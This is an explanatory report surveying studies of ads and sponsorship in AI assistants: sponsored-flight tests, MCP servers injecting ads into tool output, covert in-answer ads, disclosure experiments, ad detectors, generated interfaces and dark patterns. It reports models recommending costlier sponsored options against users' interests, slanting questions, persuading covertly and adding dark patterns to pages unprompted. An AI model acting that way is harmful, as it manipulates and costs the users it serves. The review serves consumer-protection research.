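An assistant that weighed revenue against the user's interests would not behave this way. At mid-range prices, the sponsored flight costs the user an extra $750 and earns the website $13.50 at a 1 per cent commission or $270 at 20 per cent. Under the formula *u* + *λr*, with the user's benefit in dollars, the sponsored flight is the better choice only if *λ* is above about 56 at the low commission or about 2.8 at the high one. An assistant with a *λ* of 10 would therefore reject the flight at 1 per cent and recommend it at 20 per cent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo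 behaved almost the same in both cases.

The model seems to treat sponsorship as a reason in itself to recommend an option. This can be worse for users than a financial calculation, because a website that weighed its gain against the customer's loss would be unlikely to cost the customer $750 to earn $13.50. Models also sometimes recommend sponsored flights that users can't afford. The models Wu tested recommended the sponsored flight 21 per cent of the time on average when users could afford only the cheaper one, and 31.5 per cent of the time when they could afford neither.

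### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues then tested what users could do about it. They added one of four short requests to the user's message and left the sponsor instruction in place.

| Request from the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
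| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The user's request for a table worked best under all three graders. In GPT-4o, it cut the rate from 45 per cent to zero, while an operator's instruction in the system prompt to serve only the customer cut it to 26 per cent.

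The table may not explain most of the reduction, though. The same request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and a similar request without a table already cut the open-weight models' rate to 2.4 per cent. Maier and colleagues didn't test a table on its own. Their result shows that models will follow a clear rule from the user even when the operator prefers a sponsor, a useful but less surprising finding.

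Such a rule is also easier to state for flights than for most purchases. Someone who asks for a good mattress for a bad back needs advice because they can't say which criterion should decide the choice. A table wouldn't help if the operator supplied only sponsors' products, because the model couldn't list any others. It would also do little for someone in a financial emergency who asks what to do and has no options to compare. Maier and colleagues think that protecting those users depends on how developers train their models.

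### Who the assistant works for

Models don't always favour sponsors. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes tests of agents that shopped for a user on a mock web page with eight products. For each trial, the researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices and ratings, and randomly attached tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". The agents were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag, but more likely to choose one that the platform had endorsed.

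So the word "sponsored" counted against a product with the shopping agents, while a sponsorship deal helped an airline in Wu's test. One obvious difference is that the shopping agents were buying for a customer and saw the label on somebody else's page, whereas Wu's models worked for the website, which told them about its own partners.

Wadi and Ma (2026) examined this difference in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* by changing whom the agent represents. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty for a "Sponsored" label became weaker when the system prompt said that the agent worked for a booking platform. This suggests that an operator could tilt recommendations a little without mentioning favouritism, although a smaller penalty is not the same as a preference for sponsors. "You work for the booking platform" would also look much more innocent than "favour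 these airlines" if the system prompt leaked.

### Newer models

The leading models in Wu's test are now out of date. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 models, Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 also have successors. The replication adds two Qwen models from early 2026, which recommended the sponsored flight in 81 and 73 per cent of trials, but both are small models that can run on modest hardware.

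*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, in September for a subtler kind of influence, through the assistant's choice of what to ask the user. One copy of the model asked a simulated shopper a question. Based on the answer, another copy recommended one of two products, but it was not told which was sponsored.

When the prompt included the fact that the platform would benefit from one product but instructed the model to remain helpful, none of the 40 recommendations changed. When the prompt instructed the model to ask about the sponsored product's best feature and avoid its rival's, the share of sponsored recommendations rose from 40 to 70 per cent. Twelve of the 40 shoppers got a worse product, and none got a better one.

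In one of Li's examples, headphones A and B have the same battery life, but B is more comfortable and A is better in another respect. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, the shopper honestly answers comfort, and the assistant recommends B. But if the shopper cares about that other feature three times as much as comfort, A is the better buy. Every statement in the conversation is true and the recommendation follows from the answer, so someone reading the transcript couldn't tell which product was better for the shopper, but could see that the question was one-sided. Another model checked 20 of the slanted conversations and found all 20 recommendations consistent with what the shopper had said, but it also noted that none of the conversations had covered the real trade-off between the products.

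The result for the mild instruction is encouraging, but an effect on 5 per cent of recommendations could easily have gone unnoticed in 40 cases, and the shoppers and products were artificial. The instruction affected only the question, whereas Wu's models knew the sponsors when they made the recommendation. GPT-6 Sol might therefore still choose the expensive flight in Wu's test. Its response to the explicit instruction shows that a newer model will slant its questions if an operator tells it to.

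### What this means for real products

None of these experiments shows that ChatGPT favours its advertisers. The prompts told the models who the sponsors were, and OpenAI says the model writing ChatGPT's answers doesn't ordinarily receive this information. The experiments show what could happen if OpenAI provided it. Making the model favour sponsors wouldn't require retraining or a complicated system, because one polite sentence in the prompt changed most models' recommendations.

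The separation is more valuable because the models provide little protection of their own. Claude's refusal to promote payday lenders suggests that developers can train some protection into a model, at least against obvious harm. But the same model often recommended the expensive flight when reasoning was off. The studies don't test for bias that comes from training.

Wu's setup is closer to a travel company's own assistant than to ChatGPT. Expedia, Booking.com and Trip.com all offer one, and companies like these earn money when customers book. A business that builds an assistant on someone else's model usually writes its own system prompt, and OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers doesn't bind it. Wu and colleagues didn't examine what these companies tell their assistants, but they argue that websites, as well as model developers, should have to show that their chatbots put users first.

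### Sponsored text from outside tools

Sponsored content can also reach a model without the operator's involvement. Assistants increasingly use outside tools, such as a flight search or a shop's catalogue, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The assistant sends a request to an MCP server, and the model reads the response, including any ad the server's owner has put in it. Keeping ChatGPT's ad system separate from its answers doesn't block these ads, because they never pass through that system.

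Pouryousef and colleagues looked for such ads in November 2026. Of 101,363 open MCP addresses, 579 (0.57 per cent) showed evidence of advertising. The researchers sent harmless test queries to the servers' tools and received ads from 226 servers. These figures are a lower bound, because many other servers require a login. The study didn't measure how much people use each server, so it doesn't show how many people see the ads.

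At least 173 advertising networks now offer to show ads to agents or chatbot users, but on about half of the 226 servers the owners had inserted the ads themselves. Most of these ads were affiliate links, which pay the owner a commission if someone buys. Such a link may lead to a product that the tool would have listed anyway, in which case the payment changes nothing for the user. The researchers identified only 197 ads, on nine servers, as sponsored items that the owner had added, and these are the most likely to change which products the model considers.

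Many of the ads depended on what the user seemed to want. When the researchers repeated a query, the sets of ads the server returned overlapped by 94 per cent on average. When they kept the topic but changed the purpose, for example by adding an intention to buy, the overlap fell by about 40 percentage points.

Only 9.3 per cent of the ads carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 65 per cent of the links hid their destination. When an ad has no label, a model has none to pass on, and shopping agents can't apply the penalty they give to products tagged "Sponsored".

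Text can sway a model even when nobody paid the tool to include it. In *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, Alhamoud tests 19 persuasive techniques used in product-comparison articles, such as flattering framing. The techniques changed how all seven models tested, including GPT-5.4, ranked products. Shopping websites can also influence agents through layout. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents on simulated shops that list the shop's preferred products first, give them badges or preselect extras, though the agent can still re-sort the results or decline.

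Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP servers attach a standard note to each ad, stating who paid for it, why it appeared and where its link leads. The assistant's software could then show the note to the user even if the model left the sponsorship out of its answer. The proposal relies on server owners to declare their ads, but the software could check those declarations against the links, many of which contain a code identifying who earns the commission.

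## Do users notice sponsored content, and does it change their choices?

A "sponsored" label protects people only if they notice it and treat the advice with more caution. Wu and colleagues found that models often fail to mention sponsorship unprompted, so the operator usually has to add the label. But in one experiment, about half of users missed a label on answers that contained ads. In a larger experiment, a clear label and a warning made little difference to what people chose.

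### Ads woven into a chatbot's answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and put ads in its answers. (The published version appeared in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*.) It worked like this:

1. A language model matched the conversation to one of 576 narrow topics, such as tourist destinations.
2. It used the chat history to guess the user's demographics, interests and personality.
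3. The system picked one of ten products for that topic at random, to stand in for an ad auction.
4. Instructions in the prompt told the chatbot to work the product subtly into its answer where it was relevant.

The researchers recruited 179 people in the US and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants wrote stories, planned meals, drafted cover letters and then chatted freely. Some used a chatbot without ads, some used one with unlabelled ads, and the rest used one that put a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer containing an ad. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, both now several generations old.

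The chatbot advertised products nearly eight times per conversation on average. In the groups shown ads, 67 to 88 per cent of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. "I felt like it was just giving suggestions," one participant said. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four people clicked it. Participants were more likely to ask the chatbot why it was showing ads, or tell it to stop, than to click the link.

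People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When the ads were labelled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the ad instructions made a model worse at other tasks. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 64.6 to 62.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge and from 30.8 to 28.2 per cent on programming problems. Its scores on four other tests changed by less than a point. The two drops are about six questions out of 250 and four out of 164, which could easily be chance. The difference was clearer in open-ended conversation, where GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the version with ads lower marks in every category.

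The study was small, and only 58 people were shown labelled ads, so the finding that half missed the label has a margin of error of about 13 points. In slides published by the FTC, a discussant noted that the sample makes some of the null results less convincing and asked whether sponsored search results would have produced the same pattern. The chatbot also advertised at every relevant opportunity. A real product would probably show fewer ads, which might annoy people less but be even harder to spot.

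Tang and Shin (2026) argue in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. Nobody in their experiment had to choose a product, so it is better evidence about what people notice than about what they buy.

### What people choose when the assistant is selling

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the US to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly chose one in five of the displayed books to be sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

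Some participants used an ordinary search page. Others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the model showed them five books at a time.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detected the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
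| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero, and so did most participants overall. Only 22 per cent of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but they usually named the right book.

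The chatbot that only put sponsored books first did not sell significantly more of them than the search page did. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points, and all five models were about equally persuasive.

The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the true reduction could be as large as 12 points, which would still leave most of the chatbot's influence in place. This comparison is also weaker than the others because the researchers tested the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants.

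Detection was highest with the labels, but only 35 per cent. Some people may have seen a label but not thought of open promotion as bias, so we can't tell from this figure how many missed the labels.

The persuasive chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, on average, and nearly always praised it more warmly. They rarely made things up. The techniques most closely associated with successful persuasion were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. This may help explain why the labels had so little effect, since a "Sponsored" label warns readers about the sponsored book but not about the flat descriptions of the other four.

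It is less clear that the persuasion made anyone worse off, which it would have to do to count as distortion. After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, and the versions did not differ significantly. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by 1.2 percentage points on the search page and by about 5 points in the persuasive versions, where roughly one in seven of the people who had wanted the book changed their minds.

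The random choice of sponsors probably limited the harm. All five books matched the request reasonably well, and the sponsored one was no more likely than the others to be bad. A real publisher might pay most to promote a book that readers wouldn't otherwise choose. The stakes were also low, since the average book cost $7.40 and participants weren't spending their own money. People may be harder to persuade when they are buying a laptop, though they would also lose more if persuaded.

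### What a warning has to say

A disclosure can work better if it explains what the chatbot is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this with 1,500 British adults, who talked in July to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a political campaign. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. A third saw the same label and could also read the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for, how it would persuade them and that it should hide its goal.

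Without disclosure, the conversation moved people 12.6 points towards the campaign's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 13.1 points with the AI label. Nearly everyone remembered the label, but nearly everyone in the group without one also realised they were talking to an AI, so the label added no new information. Reading the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points.

Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. In this experiment, telling people they were talking to a chatbot made no difference.

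These results seem to conflict with the book experiment, where people were also warned that the chatbot would promote something. But that warning was much vaguer. It didn't mention that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them, or what methods it would use. This could explain the difference, but so could the subject, since people may resist political persuasion more than a book recommendation. A useful next experiment would show shoppers the chatbot's sales instructions.

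Warnings also change what people think of a chatbot. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a banner above a chatbot that flattered its users. Warnings about the flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less inclined to return, but had limited effect on whether they followed the chatbot's advice. A banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI did not measurably change how people saw it.

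*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) found much larger effects from an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. The interface reduced how far the chatbot shifted people's beliefs, and it lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations relative to the control group. Even after the researchers explained the chatbot's real incentive to everyone, people who had used the interface rated the chatbot's advice lower than the control group did. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups, so one company's manipulative chatbot could reduce trust in its honest competitors.

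For users, lower trust in a manipulative chatbot is an improvement. It is a cost only to the operator.

### The least noticeable ads get the best ratings

Operators often train their models on people's ratings, so it matters which ads people rate highly. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,576 judgements of where an ad should go. The researchers took 258 conversations and put the same short text ad in four places: before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Raters compared two versions at a time, with the ad labelled "Sponsored" in both or in neither.

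The researchers turned the comparisons into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so 0.25 is average. The estimated share of comparisons that one position wins against another is its score divided by the sum of their two scores. An unlabelled ad late in the answer scores 0.35 for overall preference and one before the answer scores 0.13, so the late ad should win about 73 per cent of comparisons that don't end in a tie.

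| Position of the ad | Noticeable, no label | Preferred, no label | Noticeable, with label | Preferred, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Raters most often preferred the late position, where ads were least noticeable, both with and without labels. When they found one ad more noticeable and also preferred one version overall, they chose the version with the more noticeable ad only about 30 per cent of the time. Without labels, they also judged the late position the most trustworthy and least manipulative.

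This doesn't prove that people want companies to hide ads from them. An ad before the answer makes the reader wait, and raters nearly always preferred the version that read more smoothly. They also knew each answer contained an ad, because one question was about how easy the ad was to notice.

But a model trained on the ratings would learn which version people preferred without learning why. It would learn to put ads after the answer if the ads in its training examples were labelled, but late in the answer, where readers are least likely to spot them, if they weren't. An operator could therefore end up with well-hidden ads without asking for them, by leaving the labels out of the examples it showed to raters.

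The preferences are regular enough for a model to learn. Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to predict raters' verdicts. With three possible answers, its accuracy on new unlabelled examples rose from 37 to 56 per cent, and it beat all eight larger models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The trained model judges ads rather than writing them, but developers train assistants using reward models, which also judge outputs.

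Operators that use AI graders instead of people might get a different result. Even without labels, seven of the eight larger models preferred the version with the ad after the answer. They weren't very reliable, though, and gave inconsistent verdicts 31 per cent of the time on average when the order of the two versions was swapped.

Training on clicks could also favor ads placed after the answer, since raters said they would be most likely to click an ad there, with or without a label. But they had to pick one ad to click, and nobody measured what they would do in a real product.

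### Software that detects ads inside answers

Software might spot ads that people miss. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained and tested ad detectors on 44,727 answers from Copilot, Perplexity and two other AI search products. Language models had inserted ads into about a third of the answers.

The best detector labels each piece of text as part of a product's name, an advertiser's name, the rest of an ad or none of these. It found 99.8 per cent of the ads in the original test set. Its F1 score, which combines the share of ads found with the share of detections that are correct, was 0.997 out of 1.

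The researchers then imagined an advertiser trying to get past an ad blocker. They had newer models insert ads in four styles. The ads could be overt or covert, and could appeal either to emotion or to reason. A covert, rational ad might mention a travel company's low prices as one useful fact among several. That style was the hardest to detect:

| Detector | Original ads | Overt, emotional ads | Covert, rational ads |
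|---|---|---|---|
| Best detector, which labels each piece of text | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| MiniLM, which compares pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 93.2% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, a lightweight detector | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.0% |

The random forest would be the easiest to run on a phone, but it missed more than half of the covert ads. The best detector performed well, but the researchers didn't keep rewriting each ad until it got past the detector, as a determined advertiser might.

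False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice. The best detector wrongly flagged about 0.2 per cent of answers without ads. If one answer in 100 contained an ad, 100,000 answers would produce about 1,000 correct alarms and 220 false ones, so 18 per cent of alarms would be wrong. In the test set, where 31 per cent of answers contained ads, only 0.5 per cent of alarms were wrong.

These detectors flag text that reads like an ad, whether or not anyone paid for it. They may miss a paid recommendation that is worded neutrally, for example if an assistant chose the $80 shoes because of a commission but described them like any other pair.

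### Which findings apply to ChatGPT

Most of these experiments test ads inside the answer, whereas ChatGPT's standard ads appear below it, so we can't use the results for persuasive chatbots to judge how well ChatGPT's ads work. The finding that half of users missed a label doesn't apply directly either, because that label was a small link under an answer with an ad hidden inside it, while ChatGPT's label is attached to a separate box.

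In the book experiment, the closest comparison to separate ads is the chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. Its users chose sponsored books about 7 percentage points more often than chance, compared with 41 points for the persuasive chatbot. Most of the influence disappeared without persuasion, which supports OpenAI's claim that separation matters. The comparison is inexact because the sponsored books were among the chatbot's own recommendations, and an ad's design can also affect choices.

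*LLMAdBench* also offers OpenAI some support, finding that people preferred labelled ads to come after the answer, which is roughly where ChatGPT puts them. But they were also slightly less noticeable there than in any other position, so the preference doesn't show that people recognise them as ads. Researchers could test this by showing people real ChatGPT screens and asking which parts someone had paid for.

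The persuasion results apply much more directly to sponsored agents, which OpenAI is testing, and to shopping assistants run by retailers, because in both cases a business can instruct the model that talks to the customer. Users would know from a label with the company's name who they are talking to, but the political experiment suggests that they would be better protected if they also knew what the company had instructed the chatbot to do.

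### Why operators might prefer weak labels

Operators that sell ads inside answers seem to face a dilemma. Clear disclosure makes people trust the assistant less, and they may stop using it. People rate the answers more highly when the ads are hidden, but hiding them is illegal in many places and risks a scandal.

There is fairly good evidence that warning users about what a chatbot is doing, or labelling it, lowers trust. Trust fell in all three experiments that measured this. It is less certain that hiding ads increases sales. In the book experiment, sponsored books made up 55.5 per cent of choices with the warning and labels and 61.2 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions reduced the share to 40.7 per cent, because the chatbot toned down its sales pitch.

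An operator can label its ads and keep most of the sales they generate. Users of the unlabelled chatbot chose sponsored products more often than the 20 per cent expected by chance, and 86 per cent of that increase remained when the ads were labelled. A company has little reason to risk prosecution for the other 14 per cent when a small "Sponsored" label satisfies the law.

Operators have an incentive to choose a label that meets the legal requirement but has little effect on users. A fuller disclosure could halve the assistant's influence and make people think worse of the company, so few operators would adopt one voluntarily. Regulators who want labels to protect people would have to specify the wording and test whether it changes people's choices. Operators that keep ads separate from the assistant's answers would lose less from such a rule, because they have no sales instructions to disclose.

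## Do generated interfaces and visual ads open a new route for distortion?

In September and October 2026, OpenAI began testing sponsored agents, announced ads with large pictures, and let ChatGPT build parts of its answers from charts, forms and buttons. With these tools, an operator could steer a user's choice without changing the answer's wording. Research on online shopping suggests that some kinds of steering would work, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI uses its generated interfaces to favour advertisers.

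### Answers made of charts and buttons

OpenAI presented Intelligent UI (user interface) on 7 October, when it released its GPT-6 models to all ChatGPT users. For each question, the model decides whether to reply in text alone or to add graphics, charts, forms and buttons. Wheatley (2026) reports in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* that the model builds these from a library of components it learned in training. Basic questions still get plain text, but users can ask for an interactive version of any answer.

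In one OpenAI demonstration, a user asked how to put together a seven-speed bicycle, and ChatGPT replied with pictures of the main parts and a button for more detail about each. In another, it planned a roast lamb dinner, with a recipe that recalculated the ingredients when the user changed the number of guests. GPT-6 can also build small tools such as calculators and games, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* (Kanchwala, 2026).

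Google introduced something similar in November 2025 with Gemini 3. In one version, called dynamic view, the model writes the code for a custom page while the user waits. Someone who asks about Van Gogh might get a gallery to tap through, with the story behind each painting.

The two methods could go wrong in different ways. With a component library, OpenAI's designers decide in advance what a product card looks like and whether it has a "Buy" button, and the model chooses components and fills them in. A slanted component would affect every answer that used it, so outsiders might well notice. A model that codes each page from scratch could favour a seller in one answer and not in the next, which would probably be harder to notice.

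Intelligent UI is available on the Free and Go plans, which are also the plans with ads. On a plain reading, OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers now covers the layout too, since the cards and buttons are part of the answer. But generated interfaces could make separate ads harder to recognise, because a sponsored box would stand out much less below a row of product cards than below three paragraphs of text.

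### Ads with pictures

ChatGPT's first ads were mostly text. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026), they showed a company's name, logo and link in a "sponsored" section under the chat. The visual format OpenAI announced on 5 October gives pictures much more space. The pictures can show the product in use or the experience it makes possible, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

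OpenAI chose to show the new ads first to people waiting for ChatGPT to make an image. In OpenAI's own mock-up, an ad for "Heirloom Grocery" appears during the wait, with pictures of food and a "Learn more" button. The ads were live by 10 November. Schwartz (2026) found in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* that they appear under the headline "Here's an ad while we create your image" and disappear when the image is ready. Another user reported an ad for pet food in a conversation that had nothing to do with pets.

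These ads are unlikely to distort an answer, because the user asked for a picture, not advice, and the ad is labelled and separate from the picture. They do give OpenAI a small financial interest in longer waits, since a faster image generator leaves less time for an ad. There is no sign that OpenAI has slowed image generation down, and users would probably complain if it did. The ad also disappears, so users can't scroll back to check what ChatGPT showed them.

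The standard ads have also grown. In late October, OpenAI began rolling out a wider ad card that takes up more of the conversation on desktop screens (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*). The new card uses existing ads, so advertisers didn't have to do anything. OpenAI also made multi-image ads available to all advertisers. Ads in web search grew more prominent in much the same way.

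At OpenAI's invitation, Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify, which check whether brands' ads appear in suitable places, are developing trial evaluations of ChatGPT. Integral Ad Science says it can assess OpenAI's safeguards independently while protecting the privacy of real conversations. If so, a similar arrangement could test whether users recognise the ads, or whether generated layouts favour advertisers. So far, the published results are mostly about sales. One measurement firm found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3 per cent less for each customer attributed to ChatGPT ads than its benchmark for paid search, but this doesn't show whether those customers made a good choice.

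### Sponsored agents

OpenAI announced its test of sponsored agents on 16 September. Users can ask a business's agent about a product's specifications or uses, then visit the company's website. The chat is clearly marked as advertising, according to the Korean news article *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026). OpenAI says it keeps these chats separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversations.

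A label on a whole conversation is much harder to miss than a small link under one answer. But it may not be enough, since shoppers in the book experiment mostly kept choosing sponsored books despite a warning and labels. A hotel chain's agent could answer every question about its rooms truthfully and never mention the cheaper hotel next door. People expect that from a receptionist, but they may be less prepared for it from a chatbot they reached through ChatGPT, seconds after getting impartial advice there.

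An industry source quoted by 최 sees the strategy as turning people's questions and comparisons into places to advertise. OpenAI's tools for improving ads will also be able to adapt an ad's wording to the conversation. OpenAI's software may therefore write part of the ad as well as the whole answer above it. Users would then no longer be able to recognize the ad by its style, so the label would matter more.

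| Format | Where the label sits | Who writes the words |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent UI | No ad label, since it is part of the answer | The GPT-6 model that answers the question |
| Google's generated interfaces | No ad label on the model's own answer | The Gemini model |
| Standard ChatGPT ad | On the box below the reply | The advertiser, sometimes with changes by OpenAI's software; a separate model adds an introduction |
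| Visual ad | On the ad, under a headline that also calls it an ad | The advertiser, sometimes with help from OpenAI's software; OpenAI supplies the headline |
| Sponsored agent | On the conversation with the agent | A model that represents the business |

### Steering without a false sentence

Plain text can steer people too, since one product has to come first and the writer can leave things out. Whoever designs a screen has several more decisions to make:

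- **Order.** Which product comes first, and which ones appear only after scrolling or tapping?
- **Size.** Does every product get the same space?
- **Pictures.** Does each one have a picture, and are some more flattering than others?
- **Default selection.** Is one product already selected when the screen appears?
- **Columns.** Which attributes can the user compare at a glance? A table with a column for price but none for running costs favours products that are cheap to buy and expensive to own.
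- **Next button.** Does the most obvious button lead to a purchase, a comparison or another question?

Suppose someone asks for an air purifier for a bedroom of 25 square metres and plans to use it for three years. The assistant finds three that are equally quiet and reliable, and shows them in a table sorted by total cost:

| Purifier | Price | Largest room | Filters per year | Cost over three years |
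|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | $150 | 30 m² | $20 | $210 |
| Alder | $120 | 30 m² | $60 | $300 |
| Cedar | $180 | 32 m² | $45 | $315 |

Birch is the obvious choice. It costs $30 more than Alder to buy, but the cheaper filters make up for that in nine months.

Suppose the assistant shows the same products as three picture cards. Cedar comes first, on a larger card with a photo of a sunlit bedroom. Cedar is already selected, and the button at the bottom reads "Continue with Cedar". Each card shows the price and room size in large type, with the filter cost and three-year cost in small type underneath.

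The cards show every number in the table correctly. But a user who wants to compare running costs has to find them in small type on three different cards. The large type shows room size, where Cedar leads, but that makes no difference in this bedroom. Cedar is also preselected, so a user who wants Birch has to change the selection before pressing the button.

A user who buys Cedar instead of Birch pays $105 more over three years for no benefit. If the cards had this effect on 15 shoppers in every 100, those 15 would together lose $1,575. If Cedar's maker paid a 10 per cent commission and the others paid nothing, the operator would earn $270 from those 15 sales.

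This counts as distortion only if the commission influenced the layout, for example if the operator tested both versions on users and kept the one that earned more.

### Which layouts change what people buy

Position matters most when there is a lot to look through. In *The Power of Rankings* (2018), the economist Raluca Ursu used data from an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some visitors hotels in random order. Hotels near the top got more clicks because of their position. But once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position had no further effect on whether they booked it.

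The order of three purifiers on one screen may not matter much, because most people will look at all three. Which three the assistant shows matters more. If it chose them from 200, the other 197 are effectively hidden. The layout also affects what users see, since one with room for only three large cards leaves out products that a table of ten would include.

The evidence on defaults is stronger. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with over 70,000 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to take it from 50 per cent of choices to 75 per cent. Defaults influenced consumer decisions more than environmental ones, but the results varied widely, and in a few studies the default had no effect or reduced uptake. Someone about to spend $180 may also check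 the selection more carefully than someone filling in a form.

Häubl and Murray (2003) provide some evidence on columns as well in *Preference Construction and Persistence in Digital Marketplaces*. They studied shoppers who used a tool that recommended products based on a few attributes. The shoppers gave more weight to whichever attributes the tool included and continued to do so in later choices without it. In the purifier example, putting room size in large type could make people care about it.

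In the most recent experiment, *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) added dark patterns to 55 real websites, most of which sell things, and gave people and AI agents tasks to complete there. The 29 human participants thought the dark patterns looked realistic, and most didn't realise that the researchers had added them.

| Dark pattern | What it does | How often people and agents avoided it |
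|---|---|---|
| Preselection | Switches on an option that benefits the company | Less than half the time |
| Hidden information | Obscures a cost or another important fact | Less than half the time |
| Trick wording | Confuses people, for example with a double negative | Less than half the time |
| False hierarchy | Uses size or order to mislead people about which option is best | More than 85% of the time |

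These results suggest that, in the purifier example, the preselected card and the small type are more dangerous than the large card and the first position. People can see that one card is bigger and discount it. They are more likely to miss a preselection they would have to undo or small type they would have to look for.

*SusBench* may understate the influence of size and order on people who want advice. Its participants had a task, so they had some idea of what they were supposed to choose. Someone who asks an assistant which purifier to buy doesn't know yet, and might reasonably take a large card at the top as a recommendation. The study is also small and tested dark patterns on ordinary websites, not in an assistant's answers.

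Dark patterns may harm some people more than others. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which dark patterns made people much more likely to sign up for a service they didn't want, and less educated people were more susceptible. Using an AI agent to shop wouldn't solve the problem, because the five agents tested in *SusBench* were susceptible to much the same dark patterns as the human participants.

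### Dark patterns in pages that models write

A model might also produce a manipulative layout without being told to. Krauß and colleagues (2025), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, asked 20 people to build pages for an imaginary online shop with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4. Participants first requested a product page or a checkout, then asked for changes that would serve a business goal, such as making customers more likely to buy. None of the prompts mentioned dark patterns.

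All 20 pages that participants made with GPT-4 contained at least one dark pattern. The average was five and the highest was nine. GPT-4 never warned participants about them, and only four participants had concerns about what they had made. Calling these dark patterns unprompted is a little misleading, because the participants had asked for more sales. But GPT-4 could have suggested other ways to increase sales, such as clearer photos or a better returns policy.

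In *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, Chen and colleagues (2025) had versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama generate 312 components for shopping websites, such as search boxes and product reviews. More than a third of the components contained at least one dark pattern. The most common kinds hid important information, limited what users could do or created a sense of urgency. Dark patterns were more common in components that mattered more to the company's interests.

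Models probably learn these habits from the web, where shopping sites commonly use dark patterns. Models are also good at producing dark patterns. Guo and colleagues used language models to help create the ones in *SusBench*, which most participants took for part of the real websites.

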